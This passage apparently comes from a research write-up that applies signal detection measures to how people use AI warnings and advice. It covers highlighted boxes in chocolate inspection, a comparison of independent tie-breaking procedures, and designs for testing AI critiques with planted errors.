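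With boxes, d′ after a verdict of "faulty" rose by almost one unit. People caught many more faults and rejected sound chocolate slightly less often. After a verdict of "okay", which never came with a box, d′ barely changed. This is good evidence that pointing to a problem can help people detect it, rather than only making them more suspicious. The values of d′ are rough because they pool 30 people. The comparison also doesn't show how much the AI helped overall, since everyone saw its verdict.

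A false alarm from the AI did little harm because people could check it easily. They looked at the box, saw an undamaged bar and usually accepted the chocolate. They also decided a second faster than without the box. A complaint that quotes a line of code and gives an input that breaks it may be almost as easy to check. It is harder to check a complaint that a paper's argument relies on a doubtful assumption, so false complaints of that kind could do more harm.

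### A correct warning about the wrong place

When the boxes marked the wrong bar, people missed 54% of the faults, compared with 29% when they saw only the AI's verdict. The AI had correctly reported that the chocolate was faulty, but people found nothing wrong inside the box and often concluded that the whole mould was fine.

Eye-tracking data from Müller and colleagues support this explanation. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the real fault in only 54% of these trials, compared with 75%. These are averages, and participants differed widely. Some searched thoroughly despite the box, while a few hardly searched at all.

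Boxes therefore help overall only if they are in the right place often enough. A correct box prevented about 31 misses per 100 faults, and a misplaced one caused about 25. When the AI reports a real fault, boxes reduce misses as long as at least 45% of them mark the right bar. In the experiment, 82% did. This calculation assumes that people would trust a less accurate system just as much, but that trust might not last.

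Similar mistakes could happen with AI critiques. If a paper has one planted error and the AI criticizes a different passage, a reviewer may refute the criticism and then approve the paper. A reviewer who believes the false criticism will reject the paper for the wrong reason. Studies of AI assistance should therefore report results separately for criticisms that identify the planted error and those that don't, and should count rejections based on that error as well as overall verdicts.

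### Can people tell good advice from bad?

AI critiques contain both correct and spurious complaints, so their value depends on how well people can tell the two apart. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar ability in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and identifying deceptive hotel reviews.

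One analysis of several datasets treated advice-taking as a detection task, counting following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgement, the person adopted its view 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The c of about 0.63 means they were also reluctant to change their minds. In four of the datasets, some people received explanations of the AI's decisions, but the explanations didn't consistently make them better at judging the advice.

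Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure that keeps the judgements independent. A person and the AI each decide alone. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
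| Second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But the second person was hardly better at telling when the AI was right. The gain came mainly because the second person sided with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. The procedure also takes more work, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

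A similar procedure could work for AI critiques. One reviewer and the AI would each list their complaints without seeing the other's, and a second reviewer would judge the complaints that only one of them made. Researchers could use planted errors and clean items to check whether the second reviewer keeps the correct complaints and removes the spurious ones. The first reviewer's list would also show how many errors that reviewer found without help.

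Researchers need fewer reviewers if they record each reviewer's verdict before and after they read the critique, because every reviewer then provides hit and false-alarm rates with and without AI. But Berger and colleagues found that people tend to stick to a judgement once they have made it, so this design may underestimate how much a critique would influence someone who saw it from the start.
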